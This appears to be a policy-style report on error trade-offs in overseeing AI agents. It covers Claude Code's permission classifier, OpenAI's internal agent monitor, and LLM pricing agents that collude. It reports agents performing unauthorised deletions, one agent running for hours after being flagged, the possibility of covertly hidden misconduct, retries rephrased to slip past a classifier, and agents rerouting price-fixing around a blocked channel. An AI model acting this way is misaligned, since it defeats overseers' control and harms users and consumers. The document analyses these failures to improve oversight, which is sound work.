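The second reading releases about 95% of the acceptable actions that the filter flags, but also about 11% of the harmful ones. The filter alone would stop 104 more harmful actions and block about 80,900 more acceptable ones, or about 780 for each extra harmful action stopped. Using it alone is therefore better than using the full pipeline only if a false negative is more than about 780 times as bad as a false positive. The full pipeline blocks about five acceptable actions for each harmful one it stops, so it is better than no oversight if a false negative is more than about five times as bad as a false positive.

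If a false positive costs $1 of a programmer's time, the filter alone is the better choice only for actions that could do more than $780 of damage. Some actions could do far more than that. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a session in which Claude queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. If 300 processors cost $3 an hour each, a lost day of work would cost $21,600. Anthropic has since instructed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside service.

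The 780-to-1 figure is rough. The classifier missed about nine of the 52 actions, or 17%, which is compatible with a true false negative rate anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The gap between the filter and the full pipeline is about five actions. If the true gap were five percentage points instead of ten, the ratio would be about 1,600, and if it were 20 points, about 400. The assumed base rate matters even more. The ratio falls to about 77 if one action in 100 is harmful, and rises to about 7,800 if one in 10,000 is.

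The sample is small because a case enters it only if Claude attempts something dangerous in a real session and someone captures and labels it. False positives are much easier to count. In the example, auditors could find them all by reading the 4,826 blocked actions. Only one in about 5,900 of the actions that pass is harmful, so auditors would have to read about 59,000 to find ten. Drug regulators, by contrast, see their false negatives more easily.

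Anthropic also tested the classifier on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and the full pipeline missed 5.7% of them. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user asked Claude to clean up a set of proposed changes, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the instructions, but every fix it found made the classifier worse overall.

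### What a refusal costs

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent with a reason and tells it to find a safer way to do the task. The programmer doesn't have to do anything. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent must stop and ask the programmer. If it is running unattended, the session ends.

Suppose a retry costs 5 cents in computing and delay, while interrupting a programmer costs $5. If every false positive interrupted a programmer, using the filter alone would save money only where a false negative cost more than $3,900. That threshold would fall to $39 if every false positive led only to a retry. Lowering the cost of a refusal is therefore a reason to block more.

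But the saving shrinks as refusals become more common. With a false positive rate of 8.5%, an agent would receive 20 wrongful refusals after about 235 acceptable actions, and would then interrupt the programmer anyway. At 0.4%, the agent would reach that point after about 5,000 acceptable actions.

A refusal doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier caught a harmful action. At Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one refusal. Anthropic takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate work. However, if each session sent 26 actions to the classifier, a false positive rate of 0.4% would produce the same share of sessions with refusals, even if none of the actions were harmful.

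A refusal is more useful if the reason helps the agent correct its plan. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests a system that runs each command in an isolated environment and shows the approver what changed. In one task, the user asked the agent to run a deployment tool, which also overwrote the program's source code. In another, a command meant to update a database also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed both commands, which matched the user's requests. The new system blocked them and explained why. In the first task, the agent then copied the files itself. In the second, it backed up the database and ran only the part of the command that updated it.

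Giving the approver a report of the effects raised the cost from 1.7 to 1.9 cents a task. A decision typically took about three seconds with or without the report.

Retries also give an agent more chances to do harm. If the classifier judged each attempt independently, an agent that tried a harmful action up to three times would succeed 43% of the time instead of 17%. The classifier will probably repeat its decision on an identical command, but the agent might rephrase the command or split it into parts.

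### Whether people do better

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for most subscribers. It cited an experiment in which a research firm paid 1,053 people to do programming tasks. The participants knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, but approving it did no damage.

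The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, in line with earlier research on tired reviewers, while the classifier's rate stayed the same throughout.

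Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since it published the experiment to justify the new default and sells models that work for hours without interruption. The task was also artificial. The testers had no work of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. A programmer protecting her own company's database might refuse far more than 13.6%.

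Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers in the experiment refused, and a tester who refused one command in seven at random would also have stopped about 14% of the dangerous ones. Real users refuse 3% of permission requests, so if nearly all of those requests are harmless, people's false positive rate in normal work can't be much above 3%. That limit is still well above the 0.4% Anthropic measured for the classifier, but people refuse commands for reasons other than danger, such as a change of mind.

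People seem to consider bigger decisions more carefully. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Replacing permission requests with a classifier might therefore lose little human judgement if people still review the plan.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and the comparison covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems missed more of the harm in auto mode, that harm would not appear in the 2.4%.

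Two outside firms tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research planted synthetic attacks in records of coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the classifier. The classifier's false negative rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic doesn't say how many more acceptable actions the classifier blocked as a result. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. It tried each of 72 scenarios ten times, so the attempts were much less varied than 720 different attacks would be. Willison (2026), a software developer, welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation.

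Auto mode's errors now affect far more people. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 onward, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

### Why an independent test found 81%

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a false negative rate of 81%, almost five times Anthropic's figure. They gave Claude Code 128 tasks in software operations, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The purpose of each task was clear, but the user left the exact targets or the acceptable level of risk unstated. The researchers then compared 253 actions with an answer key showing which ones the user had authorised.

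Part of the gap comes from actions the classifier never evaluated. More than a third of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. Agents often made these edits when the command they expected to use was unavailable. On tasks that involved deleting old files, the false negative rate was 92.9%.

The classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that it did review. Together, the two rates imply that out of every 100 unauthorised actions, about 36 bypassed the classifier, 45 were reviewed but missed, and 19 were stopped. If the classifier reviewed every action, the false negative rate would fall only to about 70%, unless the classifier judged file edits better than commands.

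Most of the difference comes from the tasks. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions someone had recognised as unwanted, which probably made them more obvious than average. Ji and colleagues chose tasks where authorisation was hard to judge, and they say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. On these tasks the classifier also blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions it reviewed, slightly more than the 29.7% of unauthorised ones it stopped, so the overseer couldn't infer from a block whether an action was authorised. On Anthropic's figures, a harmful action is about 200 times as likely to be blocked as an acceptable one.

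A later study suggests that the classifier lacked information that only the user had. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same 128 tasks to OpenAI's Codex, Alibaba's Qwen Code and newer versions of Claude Code. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%).

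The three agents proposed 143 unauthorised actions, and 132 of them broke rules that were in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. For example, one user asked an agent to delete old files from a range of projects. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only that user's own files, but the user hadn't mentioned this limit. The agent tried to delete a colleague's file, and the checker approved the deletion.

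Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request, in one sentence, and had each product's checker judge the same actions again.

| Product | False negative rate, original request | False negative rate, rule stated | False positive rate, original request | False positive rate, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
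| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both error rates fell for all three products. Changing the threshold could not have lowered both. Claude Code's original rates differ from those in the first run because the checker doesn't always repeat its decisions. It missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions. When the agents repeated the complete tasks with the rules stated, none of them proposed an unauthorised action.

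These are best-case results, because Yang and colleagues wrote the rules from the answer key. Real users forget exceptions and may not know every rule. Still, writing a rule down takes very little effort. The retailer should tell both its refund agent and the monitor whether the agent may refund delivery charges, because nobody can learn an unrecorded rule from a log or a replay.

Even when checkers knew the rules, they made some errors because they could not see the results of the agent's tools. For example, an agent might cancel a job by its number when only an earlier search result shows who owns the job. Yang and colleagues tested several models as the checker, using a common procedure, and found that they missed 60% of unauthorised cancellations when they knew the rules but could not read the tool results, and 4% when they could read both. Withholding tool results, as Anthropic does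 to protect against prompt injection, can therefore cause a checker to miss unauthorised actions.

Using a more capable model as the checker didn't reliably help. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's usual checker with Claude Opus 5.5, the number of unauthorised actions missed fell from ten to one, out of 24. But Opus had declined to answer at the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false positives rose from 23 to 134. A buyer who looked only at the false negative rate would have seen a large improvement and missed the rise in false positives.

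### Cases nobody detected

OpenAI has monitored its employees' coding agents on a much larger scale, but it can't say how much harmful conduct it misses. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) summarises the company's March disclosure. A language model checks each session, including the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes of its end and passes suspicious cases to people. In five months it checked tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 sessions, many of which were tests by OpenAI's staff, led to alerts of moderate severity, and no real session led to one of the highest severity.

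If the monitor read at least 20 million sessions, it raised a moderate alert in no more than one in 20,000. This isn't a base rate of harm, because it includes alerts from the deliberate tests and excludes any harmful sessions that the monitor missed.

OpenAI's best evidence about misses is that the monitor flagged every incident that employees reported separately. If employees had reported 30 incidents, a monitor with 90% recall would have had only a 4% chance of flagging them all. But employees tend to report incidents that are easy to notice, and those may also be easy for the monitor to detect. Its record on them is weak evidence about harm that both the monitor and employees missed.

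A monitor also misses harm in traffic it doesn't cover. Tarre reports that less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the system in March. In October, METR estimated that OpenAI could monitor only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from GPT-5.5 and other models at least as strong, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The two figures may cover different traffic, so they don't prove that coverage fell. If harm were spread evenly across traffic, a monitor with 75% coverage and 90% recall on the traffic it covers would catch only about 68% of it.

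An agent can keep running long after a monitor flags it. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, links to an OpenAI report on an agent that reached an external chatbot. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began a review three minutes later, but the agent ran for another two and a half hours. This would count as a success for the monitor in an error table, whatever the agent did in those hours. Rein also notes that agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence, and that current systems still seem bad at hiding misconduct. But the known incidents could look like this even if other agents had hidden their misconduct well.

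Anthropic has to make a similar judgement about harm it hasn't seen. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from their known faults is low. One limitation the report lists is that the models may be better at acting covertly, and more aware of being tested, than the company believes.

METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report suggested to them that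 its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but did neither.

If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the small amount of harm so far is weak evidence that monitors miss little. Suppose a monitor misses 17% of harmful attempts, and only 1% of those do serious damage because the agents aren't capable enough to finish what they start. If more capable agents succeeded in 10% of the missed attempts, the damage would be ten times as great with no change in the false negative rate.

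## Which errors last, and which can be corrected

The longer an error lasts, the more damage it does. Easterbrook argued for leniency because he expected competition to reduce the harm from false negatives over time, and false positives to last as precedents. Neither expectation is reliable for AI agents. Some collusive prices last, while others collapse when a different kind of seller enters the market. A wrongful block can last a day or indefinitely, depending on whether anyone hears about it.

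### Whether high prices come down on their own

The early evidence of stable collusion comes from Q-learning, a method that predates language models. A Q-learning program keeps a table of the profit it expects from each price in each situation and updates it by trial and error. In a 2020 experiment by Calvano et al., two such programs returned to high prices after a forced cut, so the market corrected itself towards the collusive price. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, repeated the test and found that a program responded to its rival's price cut with one 1.3 times as large, so the rival lost money by cutting.

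Two practical problems made it doubtful that real firms would use such programs. Q-learning needs long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit the trained programs (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*). In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues trained their programs until the preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. A petrol station that changed its price every hour would need more than 11 years to complete that many rounds.

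A language model needs no such training. Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing sellers over 300 rounds. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. The researchers tested two versions of the instructions 21 times each, and both led to prices above the competitive level. Agents told to avoid anything that would undermine profitability earned close to monopoly profits. Agents told that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales set lower prices.

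The result held when demand changed randomly, when products differed in quality and when sellers had different instructions. It also held when sellers were told to prefer early profits to later ones, which should weaken collusion by making future punishment matter less. The average price was $1.69 with or without that instruction, for a product that cost $1 to make.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and found that the problem remained after two years of improvements in models. The agents charged $1.79 on average, about 70% of the way from the competitive price of $1.47 to the monopoly price of $1.92. They earned about 43% of the extra profit available to a monopoly.

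In the study of German petrol stations mentioned earlier (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2024), margins rose only where two neighbouring stations both adopted pricing software. The stations had real customers, so the simplicity of a laboratory market can't explain the result. Easterbrook would expect the higher margins to attract a new station. But building a station takes much longer than changing a price, and the new owner might buy the same software.

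### What breaks collusion up

Many of the laboratory experiments set an agent against a copy of itself. Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers instead, using a small DeepSeek reasoning model and then OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They told "patient" agents to maximise long-run profit and short-sighted ones to consider only immediate profit. The table shows how far above the competitive level the average price ended up.

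| Sellers | DeepSeek model | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% | 57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% | 36% |
| Two patient, but only one sees its rival's past prices | 7% | 42% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% | Not tested |
| Three patient agents | 36% | Not tested |
| Four patient agents | 11% | Not tested |
| Five patient agents | 3% | Not tested |
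| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% | Not tested |

Collusion between the DeepSeek agents weakened when the sellers had different goals or information, and five sellers never settled on a stable high price within 1,000 rounds. But adding a third seller raised prices, and pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference because the smaller one came to follow the larger one's price. Differences between sellers seem a less reliable safeguard with GPT-5-mini. Its mismatched pairs still charged 36% to 42% more than competitive sellers would, although Keppo and colleagues ran each of those conditions only five times.

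High prices may also be easier to undercut than they look, because often no seller would punish a price cut. Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared how its rival reacted with what the rival did in the original. They tested nine language-model pricing agents that had instructions but no special training. Most agents that wrote about price wars never started one. Only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel.

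Fish and colleagues observed that their agents tended to lower prices after a rival did. This fits a strategy of punishment, but it also fits a seller interested only in its current profit, which would follow a rival down by 29% to 44% of the rival's cut in Tran and Yu's calculation. Fish and colleagues have stronger evidence that the agents priced to avoid a price war. When the researchers reset a run and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding one, the agent raised its price by about 4 cents.

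An agent that keeps its price high because it wrongly expects its rival to start a price war is losing money, and it could discover this by trying a lower price. This kind of collusion should end sooner than the kind Calvano et al. found, provided that some seller tries a lower price.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested adding a third seller to a market with two DeepSeek agents. The third seller set its prices at random around $1.47, the competitive price before it entered. The agents' average price fell from $1.73 to about $1.33, slightly below the new competitive price of $1.38. Each condition had only seven runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and any extra competitor would have caused some of the fall.

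Easterbrook's mechanism can therefore work on language models, but it works best if the entrant sets prices differently from existing sellers. The evidence from the German stations is consistent with this.

### One flaw in many deployments

Entrants may not be very different. According to *The AI boom is following a familiar script*, by the consultancy Fideres, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together accounted for about 91% of consumer use in 2026, up from about 85% a year earlier. Firms' agents may be less concentrated, but firms that rent the same model share its flaws.

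Suppose fraudsters send a new style of forged invoice to 1,000 retailers. If each retailer has its own clerk, and each clerk has a 2% chance of being fooled, about 20 retailers will pay. Now suppose all 1,000 use agents built on one model, with similar instructions, and this style has a 2% chance of fooling the model. The expected number of payments is still 20, but it is likely that either almost no retailers will pay or almost all of them will. A fraudster who finds wording that works on one agent can also reuse it on the rest.

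The same concentration makes the flaw easier to find and correct. If each retailer has a 1% chance of noticing the forgery each day, a single retailer would take 100 days on average, but at least one of 1,000 retailers would almost certainly notice on the first day. If that retailer tells the model's supplier, and the supplier can fix the model, one update protects the other 999. Twenty firms whose clerks had paid would each have to discover the fraud separately.

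Each step can fail. Retailers may keep quiet about errors to avoid embarrassment. A retailer that keeps a fixed copy of a model to replay old decisions won't receive the update automatically. The update may also be wrong. If it makes the model refuse every refund to a new bank account, customers of all 1,000 retailers suffer the same false positive overnight. A supplier can limit that risk by trying the update with ten retailers first.

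Retraining can entrench a flaw. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, analyse a theoretical market in which two sellers take price recommendations from the same model, whose bias towards high prices changes as developers retrain it. If the recommendations follow that bias only loosely, competitive pricing is the only long-run outcome. Configuring the model to answer more consistently can push it past a threshold and lead to collusion. This creates a trade-off for overseers, because consistent answers also make an agent easier to replay.

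A model's supplier also can't correct flaws in its customers' instructions. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that automatically refined instructions made tacit collusion more stable, and that the strategies carried over to markets the agents had not seen. Firms could copy such instructions from one another without changing the model.

### When a wrongful block can be undone

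The Supreme Court took ten years to overrule Schwinn, but the retailer can change its monitor's threshold in a day. How long a false positive lasts therefore depends mostly on how soon the retailer learns of it.

Suppose a bank changes the format of its account numbers, and the monitor starts blocking 40 good refunds a day at a cost of $5 each. The software is equally easy to change whether or not customers can appeal to a person. If they can, the retailer might correct the rule after two days, at a cost of $400. If they can't, and an auditor finds the mistake a year later, it will have cost $73,000.

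Someone will appeal a block only if they know about it and have a reason to object. Claude Code's agent can work around a refusal without telling the programmer, the person most likely to complain. A deployer whose agents do this should have someone read a sample of the refusals.

Blocks can also persist because nobody records the work they prevent. If clerks stop giving the agent the refunds that the monitor always blocks, the monitor's rule looks harmless. The retailer could check by running old complaints through a disconnected copy of the agent with the rule switched off and asking a reviewer how many of the resulting refunds would have been right.

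This check is harder if the caution comes from training rather than from a rule in the monitor, because an overseer would need to compare the model with an earlier version to see what it no longer attempts. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* warns that heavy sanctions on coordination can make agents too cautious to cooperate even when cooperation is legitimate.

Rules fixed in law are the closest counterpart to Easterbrook's precedents. The $10,000 threshold for US banks' reports of cash transactions, for example, has not changed since 1972. Legislators have begun to write rules for pricing software. California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, targets explicit collusion through shared pricing tools, according to SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market*. The post argues that the law misses firms whose software reaches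 collusive prices independently, but that waiting may be the most realistic course because the tools are changing quickly. If a statute listed the illegal features of a pricing program, a mistake in the list would last until legislators amended it, even if every firm could change its software in an afternoon.

### Whether an overseer can correct a collusive agent

Sethi argues for stricter rules on the assumption that a firm can redesign or retrain a collusive algorithm. If so, false negatives need not last once an overseer finds them. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Anto and Vazquez tested whether oversight during pricing would bring prices down. Three language models set prices in two-seller markets under three kinds of oversight: passive logging, which only recorded what an agent did; revision, which gave the agent one chance to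 change its price; and a veto, which rejected the price outright.

No method worked best for every model. The veto lowered Claude Sonnet 4's price to the competitive level, while revision lowered DeepSeek-Chat V3's price below it. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above competitive prices under all three methods. In its notes, it treated the regulator's cap as a fixed limit, and it priced just below that limit. DeepSeek treated the cap as a target to undercut, and Claude described the lower price in its notes as its own discovery about the market.

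Turner's objection that a court would have to set prices itself applies again if an agent responds as GPT-5.4 mini did. If the competitive price is $1.47 and the overseer vetoes anything above $1.60, such an agent will charge about $1.59. Customers pay less than they would under monopoly, but the price depends on the overseer's guess. To set the cap at exactly $1.47, the overseer would need accurate knowledge of costs and demand, and a lower cap would forbid competitive prices.

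Anto and Vazquez also compared three ways to tell how an agent had understood the rule: its private notes, its public justification and a structured flag on which it disclosed its own conduct. The flag was the clearest, but none was reliable, so an overseer would have to judge a remedy by the prices that follow it.

Plain instructions have effects that are just as uneven. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, their average price fell from $2.31 to $1.04. This ended the collusion, but each seller then earned only 4 cents per unit over the $1 cost, compared with 47 cents under competition. A firm would have a strong reason to delete that instruction, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that an authority could check whether it had. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports that a similar instruction raised prices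 when given to a small DeepSeek model.

Penalties may work better than warnings because they change what the agent earns. In Garra's experiment, warning the agents that someone was monitoring the market lowered their average price from $1.73 to $1.58. Deducting expected damages from their profits lowered it to $1.51, even though nobody told them about the penalty. The deductions grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. But Garra calculated them from the exact competitive and monopoly prices, which a real authority could only estimate.

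Sometimes an overseer can change the agent's surroundings instead. In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, agents in a simulated auction could message one another, and models from every major developer used the messages to fix prices. Another model scored the transcripts and rated the conduct seriously anticompetitive in 19% to 75% of games, depending on which model was playing. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* also reports that sellers colluded more when they could communicate directly. An overseer can close a message channel in minutes. But when sellers in the first experiment were blocked from messaging one another, some arranged prices with individual buyers instead.

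Retraining has the most lasting effect, and its result depends on the rival an agent trains against. Tran and Yu trained three versions of a very small language model that at first charged far more than the monopoly price. One version, trained against copies of itself, soon charged close to the competitive price. A second, trained against a program that copied the model's last price, learned to charge the monopoly price. A third, trained against a program that undercut it, learned to match the cuts.

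When Tran and Yu paired the second and third versions each with a copy of itself, both could earn the same cartel profits. Only the third could make a price cut unprofitable, and it did so in four of nine training runs. An overseer who looked only at profits would not have seen this difference.

Even the correction that appeared to succeed did not carry over when costs and prices changed. The model trained against its own copies had learned to add about 50 cents to a cost of $1, whatever its rival did. When Tran and Yu multiplied costs and prices by ten, it still added about 50 cents, charging about $10.50 where the competitive price was about $14.70. A developer who tested the model only in the original market would have concluded that it had learned to compete.

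An overseer should therefore test a corrected agent with different costs and rivals, force it to cut its price to see how the rival responds, and repeat these tests when the model changes. The rival's response also helps the overseer choose a remedy. If the rival doesn't punish the cut and profit rises, the overseer can show the firm that its agent is losing money, and the firm will want to fix it. If the rival does punish the cut, the high price benefits the firm, which will need some other reason to give it up.

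## Who must keep the records and who bears the burden of proof

A firm that profits from its agent's mistakes may correct them only if an outsider can prove they happened, but the firm usually holds the evidence. Suppose a family subscribes to an AI agent that tidies its computer files, and 20 years of photographs disappear. The agent may have deleted them, or the disk may have failed. If a log exists, the company that sells the agent probably has it.

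Suppose 100 families in this position sue. The agent was to blame in 60 cases, and the companies kept logs in half of all cases, whoever was to blame. The court decides correctly whenever there is a log. If the families must prove that the agent was to blame, they lose all 50 cases without a log, and 30 of those are false negatives. If the court presumes that the agent was to blame whenever the company kept no log, the companies lose all 50, and 20 of those are false positives. The presumption causes more errors than it prevents if most claims are unfounded. If the agent was to blame in only 20 of the 100 cases, it produces 40 false positives to prevent 10 false negatives.

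The rule also affects how many companies keep logs. When families bear the burden of proof, a log can only hurt the company, because without one it wins every case. Under the presumption, a log that clears the agent saves the company from paying the claim. If one customer in 1,000 sues for $10,000, and 40% of those claims are unfounded, logging saves the company $4 per customer. It will keep logs if they cost less than that, leaving few cases in which the presumption could lead to the wrong result. Some companies will still lose their logs in a fire, so they must be able to rebut the presumption with other evidence, such as a technician's report on the disk.

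US federal courts use a much weaker presumption. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to deprive the other side of them. The rule covers only records that the party should have kept because it expected a lawsuit, so a company that deletes every log after a week, before anyone has complained, usually falls outside it. The rule protects companies that lose records innocently, but it also leads to more false negatives.

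### What the AI Act requires companies to keep

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires logs only for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The retailer's refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that sorted job applications for the retailer would be.

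*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to build high-risk systems that can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* (Mishcon de Reya) requires developers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and *Article 26* (European Commission) requires the same of deployers. Other laws, especially on personal data, can change the period.

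None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for hiring and the other listed purposes on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. According to the regulation's preamble, technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much.

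Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring agent that a company first sells in November 2027 could run for years without the logs required of newer systems. The delay and the exemption both reduce compliance costs, but they also allow more harm that nobody will be able to prove.

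A company could comply with Article 12 of the EU AI Act and still keep too little to replay a rejected job application. The article requires logs to record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. It specifies entries only for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and the people who checked the result. It doesn't mention a hiring agent's stated reasoning or exact model version.

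### When a European court presumes a defect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates the rules on compensation for defective products and counts software as a product. It covers products put on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. Each member state has to write the rules into its own law.

The family with the lost photographs would have to prove that the agent was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. If they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", limited to what is necessary and proportionate. If the company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. If the loss is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused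 it.

A company that kept no log could reply that it has nothing to disclose. The directive partly addresses this with another presumption, which applies to products that break mandatory safety requirements. Its preamble gives the example of a product that lacks a legally required logging ability. This presumption will help people harmed by high-risk systems once the AI Act's duties apply, but not the family, because no law requires a file-tidying agent to keep a log.

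The family would have to rely on a third presumption. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a causal link or both, the court must presume whichever the family shows to be likely. This matters most in countries such as Germany, where civil courts ordinarily require more than a bare probability. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

A developer of a high-risk system might also delete its logs after seven months, in compliance with the AI Act, and have none left when a claim arrives in the second year. Injured people have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible.

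The directive allows more false positives than the old arrangement, under which a missing log defeated the claim, but only for some kinds of harm. It compensates individuals for death and injury, for damage to property unless they use it only for work, and for the loss of data that they don't use for work at all. It doesn't let the retailer recover money paid on a forged invoice, or a driver recover an overcharge at the petrol pump. The main defendant is the manufacturer, but a deployer counts as one if it develops the agent for its own use, or substantially modifies someone else's agent and puts it into service.

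### Antitrust suits over shared pricing software

Since Twombly, US federal judges have dismissed antitrust complaints that describe only parallel conduct, and plaintiffs normally see a firm's documents and software only if the complaint survives. If the evidence of an agreement is in the software's logs, a plaintiff's complaint may be dismissed because she could not get those logs.

According to a summary on Mondaq, the hotel guests who brought Gibson v. Cendyn claimed that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had agreed among themselves to license the same software and follow its price recommendations. They also claimed that the separate licences, taken together, had raised room rates. A federal court in Nevada dismissed both claims, and the guests abandoned the first claim on appeal.

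The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, therefore never ruled on whether the hotels had conspired. In August 2025 it rejected the second claim because the guests had not alleged a causal link between the licences and a restraint of trade, as Morrison Foerster's *Algorithmic “Collusion” Theories* (2025) explains. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), competitors do not break the law by each deciding to adopt similar software. The court refused to rehear the case in December, and the Supreme Court declined to review it on 20 April 2026, according to the docket on Law360. The Supreme Court's refusal sets no precedent, so other appeals courts can still disagree.

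The federal government may argue for a stricter theory. According to Arnold & Porter (2025), another law firm, US agencies have argued that competitors who sign up after a software company invites them to act together can be treated as having an agreement, even if they never deal with one another directly. Shared starting prices could then be illegal even if each firm later departed from them. Gibson allows more false negatives than this theory would, because hotels that did coordinate through the software escape liability if the guests can't describe how. The agencies' theory would create more risk for firms that bought the software only to forecast demand.

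Tenants and the Justice Department made a stronger accusation against RealPage, which recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave it private data about their leases, and that its software used the data to recommend rents to all of them. In December 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee let the tenants' main case proceed. In Gibson, by contrast, the guests didn't claim on appeal that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data.

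RealPage agreed to settle with the Justice Department in November 2025, without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. Under the proposed terms, its software may not use competitors' private data to recommend rents, and may train on such data only if it is at least 12 months old. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited rent reductions or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

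These terms avoid Turner's difficulty because the judge doesn't have to set any rents. Their errors are predictable. A landlord who would have used current data to compete harder can no longer do so, and software that relied only on advertised rents could still learn to keep rents high.

### California's lower bar for complaints

California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, changed both the state's prohibition and the evidence a complaint needs. GovBuddy's *AB 325* (2025) reproduces the text. The law defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more persons, that uses competitors' data to influence a price or other commercial term. It prohibits using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone else to adopt the algorithm's recommended price.

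According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025), lawmakers first planned to ban algorithms that rely on competitors' private data but dropped the plan, perhaps for fear of discouraging innovation. The final definition also covers public data, though the law still doesn't reach agents that arrive at high prices independently.

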